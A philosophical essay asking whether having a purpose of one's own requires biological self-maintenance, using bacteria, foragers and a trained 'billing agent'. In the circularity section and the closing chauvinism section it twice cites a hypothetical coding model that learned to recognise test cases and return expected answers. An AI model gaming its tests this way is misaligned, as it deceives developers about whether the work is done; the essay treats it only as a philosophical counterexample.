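In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated cells with no receptors for outside chemicals. Each cell absorbs food molecules and turns them into a product through a few simple reactions. The concentration of this product controls how often the cell tumbles. This mechanism was enough for the simulated cells to move towards the resources they needed.

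A cell of this kind would not follow galactose it could not use, because the galactose would not affect the product. It could also avoid a poison that slowed its metabolism, even if it had no receptor for that poison. Egbert and his co-authors offered the model as a proof of concept, and it shows that metabolism can guide movement without a separate sensor. The model does not show that *E. coli* finds galactose this way, and Adler's mutants are good evidence that it doesn't.

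In *Behavioral Metabolution* (2012), the same three researchers simulated cells that sometimes met a compound that set off a new metabolic pathway. Because metabolism controlled the cells' movement, the compound's effect on metabolism immediately changed how they moved. This let them respond well to compounds that neither they nor their ancestors had ever met. A cell guided only by receptors could not have done this until a suitable receptor evolved.

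The best case for saying that self-maintenance explains behaviour requires a machine that both depends on pellets and monitors its store of material. Suppose somebody scatters blue pellets that yield six units of material and red pellets that destroy two in the arena. Such a machine can learn the difference by watching its store. A machine supplied by a technician can't learn it this way, because its store contains no information about the pellets.

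However, it is the reading, not the danger, that guides the learning. If an engineer attached a gauge that rose after each blue pellet and fell after each red one, the machine supplied by the technician could learn the same lesson with nothing at stake. Similarly, when the billing agent's usual way of handling dates does not work in the new programming language, a failed test can make it look for another way. But a test detects only the kinds of failure its author thought to check for, whereas a metabolism responds to anything that disturbs it, including things nobody foresaw. This gives the organism an advantage in coping with novelty, but it is not obviously a condition of having a purpose.

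### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) give a way to measure how much a system's information about its environment contributes to its survival. They start from the ordinary measure of information, which counts any correlation between the two, and then imagine scrambling the correlation while leaving everything else unchanged. If x is the system's state and y the environment's, the scramble replaces the joint probability p(x, y) with p(x) × p(y), so each state is as common as before but knowing x no longer helps predict y. They call the information meaningful to the system if scrambling it would make the system less viable.

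Suppose sugar is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right, and the cell's internal state always matches the correct side. The cell has one bit of information about the sugar. If it swims to the correct side it has a 0.9 chance of surviving the next hour, and if it swims to the wrong side it has a 0.3 chance. After the scramble, it swims to the correct side only half the time:

- intact: 0.9
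- scrambled: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6
- value of the information: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

Suppose the cell's state also reflects whether it is day or night, and that scrambling this information would not affect its survival. The cell then has two bits of information, but only one is meaningful.

The example uses the chance of survival for simplicity, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability by entropy, a measure of how widely a system's possible states are spread. A living cell stays within a tiny fraction of the states its molecules could be in and spreads over many more when it dies. A rock also keeps its form for a long time, but it would last just as long if someone scrambled its correlations with its surroundings, so it has no meaningful information.

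This measure detects the difference that did not show in the machines' next move. If a second cell swims exactly like the first but gets its energy from elsewhere, its chance of survival is 0.9 before and after the scramble, so its information about the sugar has zero value for it. The value is also zero for a mutant that follows galactose it cannot use, and could be negative if the galactose draws the mutant away from usable food.

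In *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), Sowinski and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated forager. The forager detects units of a resource with a sensor, moves according to what it detects, and dies if it does not collect enough. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime and scrambled the correlations by adding noise to the sensor. Expected lifetime barely changed with moderate noise but dropped sharply beyond a critical level, which they call the semantic threshold. Without added noise, the sensor was therefore supplying more information than the forager needed to stay alive.

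Results like this are an explanatory gain. An experimenter can use them to identify which sensors a system most needs, and can check by damaging those sensors. But the measure captures dependence and not adaptivity, because it does not require the system to monitor its own condition. A machine with the simple controller can therefore score as well as one that adjusts its behaviour to its needs.

The method also works with standards other than survival. Scrambling the billing agent's test results would sharply reduce its chance of finishing the translation, so the results are meaningful if the standard is finishing the task. They have no value for survival, because the weights and processors will last equally well either way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose viability because it comes from the system's own physical behaviour and not from a scientist's choice of what to reward. Defenders of the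 life-based criterion give the same reason. The measure presupposes that reason, so the measure cannot be evidence for it.

### DiFrisco and Gawne's critique

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that the idea of agency in simple organisms lacks a research programme. They accept that bacteria and plants tend towards some outcomes and away from others, but think biologists can already explain this by describing the mechanisms involved and showing how natural selection favoured them. In their view, goals in a further sense exist only where a nervous system represents them, perhaps in very few kinds of animal, so a general notion of agency has nothing left to explain.

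The main example is wound healing. If we say that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing it, we still can't predict when healing will fail, as when a tumour grows instead. A biologist who knows about clotting, inflammation and cell division can alter each of them and see what changes. Nobody can do the same with the organism as a whole, because altering the whole always means altering a part.

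DiFrisco and Gawne also think that goals are too easy to attribute. Animals and plants reliably approach death from many starting points, but biologists do not call death a goal. When *E. coli* runs short of glucose in the presence of lactose, it switches on the genes for digesting lactose. A gene circuit with two stable states explains this switch, even if one can call it a decision. Some patterns of convection in a heated liquid also switch between stable states.

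The life-based criterion does better here than a definition based on behaviour alone. It doesn't count death as an organism's goal, because death ends the organisation that the goal is supposed to maintain. It can also distinguish the bacterium from the heated liquid, since the bacterium builds and replaces the circuit that does the switching. Claims about precariousness are also partly testable, because a biochemist can check whether a reaction would run down outside the cell.

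DiFrisco and Gawne say little against theories of this kind. They note that organisational accounts explain agency by facts about cells, whereas the theories they mainly criticise use agency to explain those facts. But they conclude that biologists who study cells in this way could drop the word "agency" without losing anything. Fulda likewise judges that the organisational account meets the criterion of causal location but not that of indispensability.

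They also challenge anyone who thinks an organism's goals are more than adaptations to find a case in which the two differ, and presumably to show that the difference leads to different predictions. One of their own examples is such a case. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. The frenzy is a failure by the norm of self-maintenance but a success by the norm of reproductive success. The life-based norm is therefore distinct from natural selection, but it is selection that correctly predicts what the males will do.

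### Ball's and Sultan's replies

In *A response to 'Biological agency'* (2025), the science writer Philip Ball accuses the critics of a category error, because he regards agency as a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice. Nobody asks what photosynthesis explains beyond light absorption and electron transfer, because "photosynthesis" is the name for what those processes do together. He also argues that natural selection may be the reason organisms have goals, but it does not explain how they pursue them, just as it does not explain how animals see without optics and neuroscience.

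This is a fair answer to the charge that agency must be some extra force. It also gives up indispensability in Fulda's sense, since Ball expects mechanisms to explain agency completely. The comparison with photosynthesis works only if cases of agency have enough in common to count as one phenomenon. Cases of photosynthesis do, because biologists can trace the same kinds of reaction in very different plants. Ball suggests that a fox chasing a hare and a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) pursuing a bacterium are both cases of agency, but this is less convincing, because a phage cannot propel itself and mostly drifts until it bumps into a host.

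Ball also claims that adaptation "predicts nothing", because we can attribute anything a fox does to some adaptive tendency. That is unfair to evolutionary biology, which predicts, for example, how the proportion of males among a fig wasp's offspring changes with the number of mothers laying eggs in the same fig. He is right that we can't predict from adaptation alone which way a particular hare will turn. We also need to know what it can see, how tired it is and what it has learned. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how organisms combine such factors.

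The two sides also disagree about a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers describe moving triangles and a circle as chasing or helping one another. DiFrisco and Gawne take this as evidence that people see purposes where there are none. Ball replies that viewers detect a real purpose but attribute it to the shapes rather than to Heider and Simmel, who designed the movements to suggest a story. If he is right, people may be good at noticing purposeful movement but bad at telling whose purpose it serves. The dispute about trained agents is mostly about whose purpose their behavior serves.

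DiFrisco and Gawne most directly criticised Sonia Sultan, the biologist Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh. These three had argued in *Bridging the explanatory gaps* (2022) that attention to agency fills gaps left by gene-focused approaches, especially in explaining how traits develop, how organisms pass them on and how new ones arise. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that the critics had misunderstood the proposal. She regards agency as a physical result of natural processes and its presence throughout life as a testable hypothesis. She and her colleagues also reject the charge that they explain behaviour circularly by saying an organism did something because of its agency.

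Sultan's experiments show what such evidence might look like. She and two colleagues found that the seedlings of knotweed plants grown in dry soil developed longer roots in dry soil than the seedlings of well-watered plants did. Someone who looked only at the seedlings' genes would miss this. But the critics can call it plasticity that extends over two generations, and biologists were studying plasticity long before anyone proposed an agency perspective. To answer them, Sultan and her colleagues would need a prediction that follows from regarding the plants as agents but not from regarding them as plastic.

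### The dispute in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest. In an essay for Quanta Magazine that July, Ball admits that no theory of agency yet exists that could support a research programme. To develop one, he writes, researchers would have to answer questions such as how organisms arrive at their goals, whether anything in their molecules or nerves represents those goals, and how to measure agency. Henry Potter, who works on the subject with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, thinks the best way forward is to develop empirical indicators for different dimensions of agency. The philosopher Samir Okasha still suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for plasticity.

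DiFrisco argued in the same essay that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless the organisms can report their mental states. This seems too strict, since psychologists can tell rats acting toward a goal from rats acting out of habit without relying on such reports.

*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) offers a compromise that separates two questions. The first is whether a system is a candidate for having goals. It is a candidate if it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most cells and animals pass this test, and so does a whole beehive. A gene or a heart fails because it has to sit in the right place within something larger. Some stretches of DNA that carry instructions for copying themselves around the genome also pass, with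 the cell as their environment, which suggests that the test is rather generous.

The second question is whether explanations that mention goals are useful, and Bourrat and Barron think the answer does not depend on the answer to the first. A heart is not a candidate for genuine purpose, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is a good short explanation, and a full account of the mechanism would fill a book. Such shorthand can also suggest hypotheses, though it can mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

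If this is right, a biologist can use self-maintenance to identify which system a goal might belong to, but not to determine whether mentioning the goal will explain anything. Bourrat and Barron also deny that any explanation by goals is indispensable in principle, so on their view nothing in biology passes Fulda's second test. A defender of the life-based criterion could argue that a criterion can be a good definition even if it predicts nothing. The defender could instead require only that explanations by goals be useful, but, as with Dennett's intentional stance, talk of goals helps more in predicting the trained agent than the bacterium.

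## Is the criterion a definition or a discovery

If the life-based criterion is a definition, it does not have to predict anything, but it also may not tell us anything new about trained agents.

### The circularity argument

The case for excluding the trained agent has roughly this form:

1. A system has a purpose of its own only if some norm applies to it that nobody assigned.
2. Such a norm applies only to a system that maintains itself under threat of breakdown.
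3. The trained agent does not maintain itself.
4. So the trained agent has no purpose of its own.

The claim that unassigned norms require self-maintenance may be circular. If a defender uses "norm" to mean a condition that a system must meet to continue existing, the claim is true by definition, and the conclusion adds nothing to the fact that the agent does not maintain itself.

Alternatively, "norm" could have its wider meaning, a standard by which something counts as a success or a failure. The claim is then substantive, but it faces an apparent counterexample. A coding model that learned in training to recognise test cases and return the expected answers is working to a standard its developers never gave it. The defender needs an argument that this standard is not the right kind of norm, and that argument can't come from the definition.

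Circularity can also affect the evidence. Someone might point out that every known system with purposes of its own is alive. This supports the criterion only if they haven't already excluded torpedoes and trained agents for not being alive.

Truths that follow from definitions are not always trivial. Euclid had to prove that there are infinitely many primes, even though this follows from what a prime is. Similarly, someone who defines purpose by adaptive self-maintenance can still be surprised by which systems qualify. But they cannot count the exclusion of the trained agent as a reason to accept the definition.

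### Where the link comes from

Some writers link purpose to self-maintenance by definition. Rand, for example, openly defined "goal-directed" as resulting in the preservation of the organism's life. Others argue for the link or offer it as a hypothesis.

In *Life–Mind Continuity*, Oest contrasts two ways of connecting life with mind. Thompson mainly analyses concepts, and concludes that some of the concepts we need to understand human experience also apply to life itself. Fred Keijzer, who works on cognition in simple organisms, begins by marking out a field of research on how living systems use structures, processes and outside events to maintain their metabolism. He treats this as an empirical posit and expects to revise the concept of cognition as results come in. It is hard to accuse this proposal of circularity, but it also gives no reason to exclude machines, because choosing to study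 living things does not show that only they have the property being studied.

*Defining Agency* has elements of all three approaches. Barandiaran and colleagues took their conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity from the way people use words such as "action". They held that the conditions are jointly sufficient for agency because they found it very hard to conceive of a system that met all three and was not an agent. They then looked for a kind of organisation that could meet the conditions, and found that precarious self-maintenance could. They also called their definition a proposal that researchers might have to revise after testing its practical and theoretical consequences.

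Common usage supports the idea that agents act by goals or norms, but it gives much less support to the idea that those norms must arise from self-maintenance, since people speak just as readily of the norms of chess or grammar. The claim about self-maintenance depends on the argument from precariousness, which in turn depends on whether a state that is fatal to a system is thereby bad for it.

Even writers who accept the step may not reach a conclusion about life. In *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, Huffermann (2025) argues that all living systems have purposes and a basic form of cognition. But he also holds that the notions of agency and cognition drawn from studying minimal life apply more widely, so a cognitive agent need not be a biological individual.

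### Ordinary usage and stipulation

The criterion could be a report of how people use the word "purpose", a stipulation, a refinement of the everyday concept, or a claim about a natural kind. Each would need different evidence to support it. Marco Facchin finds a similar uncertainty in the search for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all and only cases of cognition meet. He argues that it is unclear whether philosophers want to capture the intuitive notion or to identify a scientific kind, and he thinks that current cognitive science does not allow us to identify such a mark.

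If the criterion describes ordinary usage, psychologists could test it with surveys. It would gain support if people stopped attributing purposes to a system once they learned it did not maintain itself. The case of the immortal translator suggests they would not, since it seems natural to say that she still wants to finish her novel. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* also starts the enactive theory from the everyday notion of an agent, which it says implies at least an individual with a capacity for action. That description does not mention the risk of falling apart.

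A stipulation cannot be false, so no survey or experiment counts against it. We can object only that it is inconsistent, useless or misleading. But it also can't be used to refute anyone. If a defender stipulates that "purpose" requires self-maintenance, a functionalist who says that the billing agent has purposes doesn't contradict the defender, because they use the word differently.

### Purpose as an explication

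The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that is more useful for a particular task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he judged the replacement by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them. Carnap accepted this change even though it clearly contradicted ordinary usage. A defender who offers the life-based criterion as an explication can therefore admit that it gives an odd result for the immortal translator.

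Carnap's own work on confirmation shows how one word can need two explications. Suppose that a blood test raises the probability that a patient has a disease from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient has the disease and E the test result. Whether the result confirms the hypothesis depends on which definition we use:

- E confirms H if it makes H more probable than before. Since 0.10 is greater than 0.01, the result confirms it.
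- E confirms H if it makes H more probable than some threshold, such as 0.5. Since 0.10 is less than 0.5, the result does not confirm it.

Separating the two removed a paradox in which every statement seemed to confirm every other. Nobody had to decide which one was really confirmation.

Judged by Carnap's standards, the life-based criterion does fairly well as a concept for biology:

- **Similarity:** It keeps the connection between having a purpose and being able to fail, and it excludes thermostats. It fits poorly with the salmon and the botanists.
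- **Exactness:** Operational closure is precise enough for Beer and his co-authors to count the processes in a glider. For real cells, however, the answer can depend on the choice of timescale.
- **Fruitfulness:** It has led to models of cells that steer by their metabolism, but it is little help in predicting what a trained agent will do.
- **Simplicity:** It requires closure, precariousness and adaptivity, whereas a cybernetic definition needs only error correction.

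A problem arises when someone uses this result to correct people who talk about machines. On Carnap's view, no explication is the correct one, and each is only more or less suitable for a given use. A botanist has good reason to define "fruit" to include tomatoes, but that does not make a cook wrong to leave them out of a fruit salad. Similarly, a concept's usefulness in cell biology does not show that an engineer is wrong to say that an agent has goals of its own.

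Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and should be replaced with clearer ones. This answer helps a defender of the life-based criterion only if the clearer question still covers what people wanted to know. Someone who asks whether an agent has purposes of its own may want to know whether it would keep pursuing a result after its owners had lost interest, and the fact that the agent doesn't make its own processors doesn't settle that.

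### Purpose as a natural kind

The defender could make the stronger claim that purpose turns out to be self-maintenance, as water turned out to be H₂O. Purpose would then be a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature that explains many of their other properties. Gold is a standard example, because its atomic structure explains its density, colour and resistance to tarnish. Weeds, by contrast, are a conventional kind, since a plant is a weed only because gardeners don't want it.

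Barandiaran (2025) makes the stronger kind of claim in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, arguing that autonomous systems far from equilibrium give rise to a distinct form of causation in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

Such a claim would gain support if self-maintaining systems shared further abilities that other systems lacked and that do not follow from the definition. One candidate is a cell's ability to respond to compounds that neither it nor its ancestors had encountered. The claim would lose support if those abilities also appeared in systems that do not maintain themselves, as persistence, plasticity and changes of plan already have in the billing agent.

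Until recently, nearly every system that pursued goals flexibly was an organism. Organisms maintain themselves, correct their errors and descend from ancestors that natural selection favoured, so observing more of them does not show which of these features matters for purpose. Oest notes that all and only living things could have minds even if life and mind had different defining properties, perhaps because of contingent conditions in the environment. Similarly, every animal with a heart might also have kidneys, but having a heart would still not be the same as having kidneys. Trained agents help separate the features found together in organisms because they correct errors without maintaining themselves.

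Purpose could also turn out to be like jade, which people treated as one material until chemical analysis showed that it was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Biologists may find that self-maintenance and flexible error correction have different explanations and effects. In that case both could be natural kinds, and there would be no more reason to apply the word "purpose" to one than to the other.

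Mario Villalobos and Simón Palacios argue that a disagreement of this sort divides enactivism from Maturana's version of autopoietic theory. Enactivists treat cognitive systems as something like a natural kind, so they expect to discover what makes a system cognitive. Autopoietic theorists treat them as a conventional kind, so calling a system cognitive is a way of classifying it. Villalobos and Palacios conclude that the two views are incommensurable, rather than compatible or incompatible, because they share no standard by which one could be used to correct the other.

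Their diagnosis explains why the two schools can agree about every reaction in a bacterium and still disagree about what they have found. But "incommensurable" may be too strong. Villalobos and Palacios themselves say that autopoietic theory would have to change if the natural sciences showed that purpose is a natural property of living things, so evidence could matter to both sides. They also acknowledge, but leave aside, a problem for the conventional view. If cognition is only something that observers ascribe to systems, it is hard to explain how observers can ascribe it.

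Villalobos (2022), in *The Concept of Mind and Cognition in the Autopoietic Theory*, argues that autopoietic theory takes a functionalist approach and establishes no necessary link between life and mind, despite Maturana's famous statement that living systems are cognitive systems. If he is right, the theory from which enactivism took its account of self-production does not by itself support a life-based criterion for anything mental.

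### Dropping the word "purpose"

William James told a story in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. James's companions argued over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of, beside and behind the squirrel. The companions knew where the man and the squirrel were, so they disagreed only about what "go round" means.

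In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for such cases. The parties stop using the disputed word and closely related words, then look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find nothing, the dispute was probably verbal. The exception is when a word is so basic that no other words can express what is at issue.

To apply the test here, both sides have to stop using the words "purpose", "goal", "norm" and "agent". They can still agree that the bacterium builds the enzymes and membrane that make it up, and that it would fall apart if it stopped building them. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it becomes more concentrated, which usually helps it to keep building. The AI system doesn't build its processors or its weights, and both last whether or not it is running. It checks its code against the tests, changes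 the code until they pass, and drops a feature if the company no longer wants it.

The two sides could still disagree about what self-maintenance enables a system to do. A defender might predict that a machine that had to rebuild itself would cope better with unforeseen dangers, while a functionalist might predict that a machine with good enough sensors would cope just as well. Engineers could test these predictions by building both machines. But Chalmers counts a question as part of a dispute only if agreement on it would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original question. A functionalist whose prediction failed would probably still say that the billing agent has goals, so this disagreement is real but separate from the original dispute.

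A more stubborn disagreement is over whether anything is good or bad for the system. Both sides will say that starvation is bad for the bacterium, but a failed test seems bad only for the company, or perhaps for the agent too. We can repeat the test by replacing "bad for":

| If "bad for the system" means | Starvation, for the bacterium | A failed test, for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It tends to end the system's existence | Yes | No |
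| It moves the system away from what its behaviour corrects towards | Only when the cell steers by its energy level | Yes |
| It makes the system suffer | No evidence | No evidence |

A defender of the criterion and a functionalist could both accept the whole table. If they do, and neither has anything to add, their disagreement is only about words. This may be true of the cyberneticians and Mossio and Bich, who differ mainly over which kind of system should be called "goal-directed".

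Jonas thought that the bacterium has something at stake, in a sense that none of the three replacements captures. Chalmers' exception may apply here, because Chalmers allows that moral disagreements can be genuine even when the only word available for them is "good". Jonas and a functionalist would then have a genuine dispute about value. But if having something at stake is such a basic notion, nobody can establish by definition that self-maintaining systems have something at stake and others don't. The defender would again have to rely on the argument from "fatal" to "bad".

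Chalmers also recommends giving the rival meanings separate names. We could call an outcome a maintenance purpose if it helps sustain the system that produces it, and a correction purpose if the system adjusts its behaviour towards it. Reaching sugar is normally both for *E. coli*. Reaching galactose is only a correction purpose for Adler's mutants, which swim towards it but can't use it, and so is spawning for a salmon that dies of it. Organisms, like machines, can therefore have correction purposes that aren't maintenance purposes. With separate names, we can ask which kind of purpose explains a given behaviour without asking which kind is genuine.

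The choice of word can still matter in practice. Chalmers gives the example of "torture", because what the word is taken to cover may change how a community treats an act. The phrase "genuine purpose" can have some of the same effect, since readers may infer that other systems' purposes do not count.

### Okasha's concepts of agent

The word "agent" causes similar confusion. Okasha distinguishes two reasons biologists might call organisms agents. One is to say what distinguishes organisms from other biological things, such as organs, species and ecosystems. The other is to understand evolved behaviour by treating organisms as if they were agents. For instance, a biologist might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she "knows" it won't survive and "doesn't want" to waste resources on it. This explanation can be useful even if the rat has no such thoughts.

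He also distinguishes four concepts of agent. The definitions in this table are his, while the verdicts on the trained agent come from applying them to the billing case:

| Concept | What it requires | Bacterium | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Behaviour whose immediate cause is internal | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligent | Sensing the surroundings and changing behaviour in response | Yes | Yes |
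| Rational | Choices consistent enough to fit the pursuit of the greatest value | Unclear | Testable |
| Intentional | Action caused by beliefs, desires and intentions | No | Disputed |

None of the four concepts admits the bacterium and excludes the trained agent. Okasha thinks the intelligent concept comes closest to what biologists mean when they say that organisms really are agents, but that it would need strengthening, perhaps to exclude artefacts. Even then it would let in cells and immune systems. He suggests that it lacks the idea of autonomy. The life-based criterion can supply that idea, and so provides a fifth concept. But if theorists strengthen a concept in order to exclude artefacts, they cannot count that exclusion as a discovery.

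The distinctions also help to explain why the debate about biological agency makes so little progress. When DiFrisco says that agency is a psychological notion, he means something like the intentional concept. Sultan means something weaker when she defends an agency without conscious desire. If a bacterium has no beliefs, that counts against its agency only in the intentional sense. DiFrisco and Sultan also disagree about other things, including what an agency perspective adds to biology.

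### The same scrutiny for functionalism

Defenders of the life-based criterion can fairly reply that every science stipulates some of its basic concepts and keeps those that prove useful. Chalmers accepts that mathematicians made progress when they refined the concept of a limit, because the refined concept helped them characterise continuous functions and derivatives. Biologists have also managed without an agreed definition of life, as Huffermann points out, so the lack of an agreed definition of purpose need not be a serious problem.

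This defence is reasonable, but functionalists can use it too, and their definitions need the same scrutiny. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The billing agent fits that definition if we describe reading test results as perceiving, and a thermostat fits it too. Russell and Norvig needed a term broad enough to cover many kinds of program, and we learn nothing about a program's purposes from the fact that it fits their definition.

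A functionalist who defines a goal as a state that fixes what counts as error, and then reports that trained agents have goals, argues as circularly as the defender of a life-based criterion. The report is true under that definition, but it doesn't show that the goals are the agents' own unless having a purpose of one's own is only a matter of causal role. The functionalist has to argue for that further claim, just as the defender has to argue for the appeal to precariousness.

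## Does the charge of chauvinism hold

Critics who call the life-based criterion chauvinist may be making any of four complaints. In Block's sense, chauvinism is denying a property to systems that have it, so it is not enough to show that defenders favour organisms. Each complaint also needs its own evidence:

| What the critic objects to | What would establish the charge |
|---|---|
| Preferring carbon to other materials | Defenders reject a machine with the right organisation only because of its material |
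| Preferring one kind of organisation | A system with a different organisation has purposes of its own, or defenders cannot say why the difference matters |
| Generalising from the only agents biologists have studied | Defenders have no better support than the fact that all known agents are alive |
| Making a demand of machines but not of organisms | An organism passes despite having the feature that supposedly disqualifies the machine |

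### Carbon and other materials

Di Paolo claims in *Extended Life* to offer a "non-bio-chauvinist" definition of cognition. On this definition, a system is cognitive if it regulates its interactions with its surroundings by norms that come from its own self-maintaining identity. The definition does not mention carbon or cells, so an artificial system that produced and maintained itself in the right way would count as cognitive. Di Paolo lists how artificial, non-living systems might become cognitive as an open question.

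In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a solar-powered robot that might come close. It moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a damaged part, it orders a replacement, checks that the delivery is compatible and installs it. If it had three processors, it could eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a new one arrived. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building this robot with standard engineering tools.

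An obvious objection is that a factory makes the robot's parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on outside supplies, since our bodies cannot make certain vitamins and amino acids. This is fair up to a point, but a person breaks food down and builds proteins from the pieces, whereas the robot installs a finished leg, which is more like receiving a transplant than eating. The robot's modules also stay intact when the power fails, so someone could put it back together, which nobody can do with a cell whose enzymes have broken down.

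Schwitzgebel's variations on the robot come closer to meeting the life-based criterion. In one, acid continually eats away at the robot's shell, and the robot keeps coating it with fresh lacquer through small tubes. A robot that maintained all its parts this way, and made the replacements itself, would meet the criterion whatever it was made of. Anyone who still denied that it had purposes because it contained no carbon would clearly be a chauvinist.

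Soto and Sonnenschein come close to this position because they hold that only cells are capable of minimal agency. Most defenders of life-based criteria claim less. They may doubt that metal or silicon could do what a cell does, but that is a prediction about chemistry that could turn out to be true.

The prediction depends on how narrowly one describes the work. Schwitzgebel notices this problem in the debate about consciousness, where one side defines functions coarsely and the other replies that a different material would not perform exactly the same functions. Many materials might rebuild worn parts, but perhaps only carbon compounds could do it as fast as a bacterium does, in a space a thousandth of a millimetre wide. A defender who insists on the narrower description has to explain why speed or size should affect whether a system has a purpose.

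### Can a functional description capture precariousness

To many philosophers, "any material with the right organisation" sounds like functionalism. Di Paolo disagrees, and considers precariousness the point on which the enactive approach differs most clearly from every form of functionalism. His argument in *Extended Life* is brief, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. A functional description states what each part of a system does, whatever its material. An enzyme, for example, is whatever turns one particular substance into another.
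2. The description therefore credits each part with a positive property, the ability to do its job.
3. Precariousness is not a further ability. It is the impermanence of all these abilities, each of which will lapse unless the rest of the system renews the part.
4. No part has the job of being impermanent, so a complete list of jobs leaves precariousness out.
5. An organism's norms depend on precariousness, so a functional description leaves them out too.

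The argument has some intuitive force. Suppose engineers copied every reaction in a cell using parts that never wore out. A chart of what each part does might look the same for both, but only the cell would fall apart if it stopped replacing its parts.

A functionalist can reply that the chart was incomplete. Losing its shape at a certain rate is as much a causal fact about an enzyme as speeding up a reaction. Dependence is a causal relation too. Suppose a system has two components, A and B, each of which produces the other:

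change in A per hour = k × B − d × A

change in B per hour = k × A − d × B

Here k is the rate of production and d the rate of decay. If both are 0.1 and there are 100 units of each component, the system makes 10 units of each per hour and loses 10, so the amounts stay the same. If an experimenter then stops B from producing A, half of A disappears in about seven hours. In the copy, whose parts never decay, d is 0 and A would stay at 100. The equations contain no term for material, yet the value of d differs between the cell and the copy. The fourth step of the argument therefore seems to be wrong.

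Di Paolo could answer, as he could about simulated enzymes, that a computer can run these equations without anything decaying. This is a good answer to someone who thinks running the right program is enough. But functionalists can instead require that the component itself fall apart when nothing renews it.

A better answer is that real parts can fail in more ways than any equation lists. An enzyme may unfold, clump together with others or react with oxygen. *Every body's gotta eat* argues similarly that organisms depend on changes in what they can do which nobody could specify beforehand, so no fixed set of equations can determine their possible futures. Even if this is true, a functional role can cover failures without listing them. "Loses its ability in one way or another unless the network renews it" describes such a role, just as "fragile" describes a vase without listing every way to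 break it. Failing in more ways than anyone can list also isn't unique to organisms, since the same is true of a laptop.

Di Paolo's later work also weakens the claim that precariousness cannot be described formally at all. Beer and Di Paolo explained its different forms using the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life, whose rules don't specify any material.

Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, concludes that the enactive approach is a kind of functionalism. Functionalists usually say that a single state, such as a pain or a desire, can exist in different materials. Gonçalves says this of the organisation of a living system as a whole. Anything that had this organisation would be alive and cognitive, whether it was made of carbon, silicon or something else.

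Gonçalves also thinks enactive theorists had already moved in this direction for independent reasons. The original theory of autopoiesis required a physical boundary that the system itself produces, such as a cell's membrane. This requirement was hard to apply to animals, because skin does not perform all the functions of a membrane, such as letting in nutrients selectively. Theorists therefore came to rely on a more general notion of autonomy, which requires only that a system's processes depend on and regenerate one another.

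According to Gonçalves, every autonomous system ultimately depends on living cells or on something that performs the same function. If this is right, the criterion is not biased towards carbon, but the trained billing agent is no closer to meeting it, because it contains neither.

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, suggest how a computer might come closer. They imagine a mobile Turing machine, a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. It runs on chemical energy and computes how to find more, so its computing and its energy supply would depend on each other. They claim only that such a machine would have some degree of precariousness, "or something close to that". This caution seems right, because a machine that ran out of energy would stop but its parts would survive. Still, nothing about computation prevents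 engineers from making the parts depend on the machine's activity too, since a computer can also control the repair of its own parts.

### Is it chauvinist to prefer self-maintenance

If both sides can describe purpose in functional terms, they disagree about which functions matter. Defenders of life-based criteria choose self-maintenance because it sets a norm that nobody assigned. This is less arbitrary than preferring systems made of biological material, but it doesn't show that self-maintenance is the only source of norms.

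To prove chauvinism, a critic would need a clear case of a system that has purposes of its own but does not maintain itself. The immortal translator is the most persuasive case so far, but she is impossible. The coding model that learned to cheat on its tests is possible, but defenders will deny that passing the tests is the model's own purpose. The charge therefore remains unproven. The same cases show that defenders still have much to prove, because they claim that *only* self-maintaining systems have purposes of their own, and the example of the bacterium cannot establish that.

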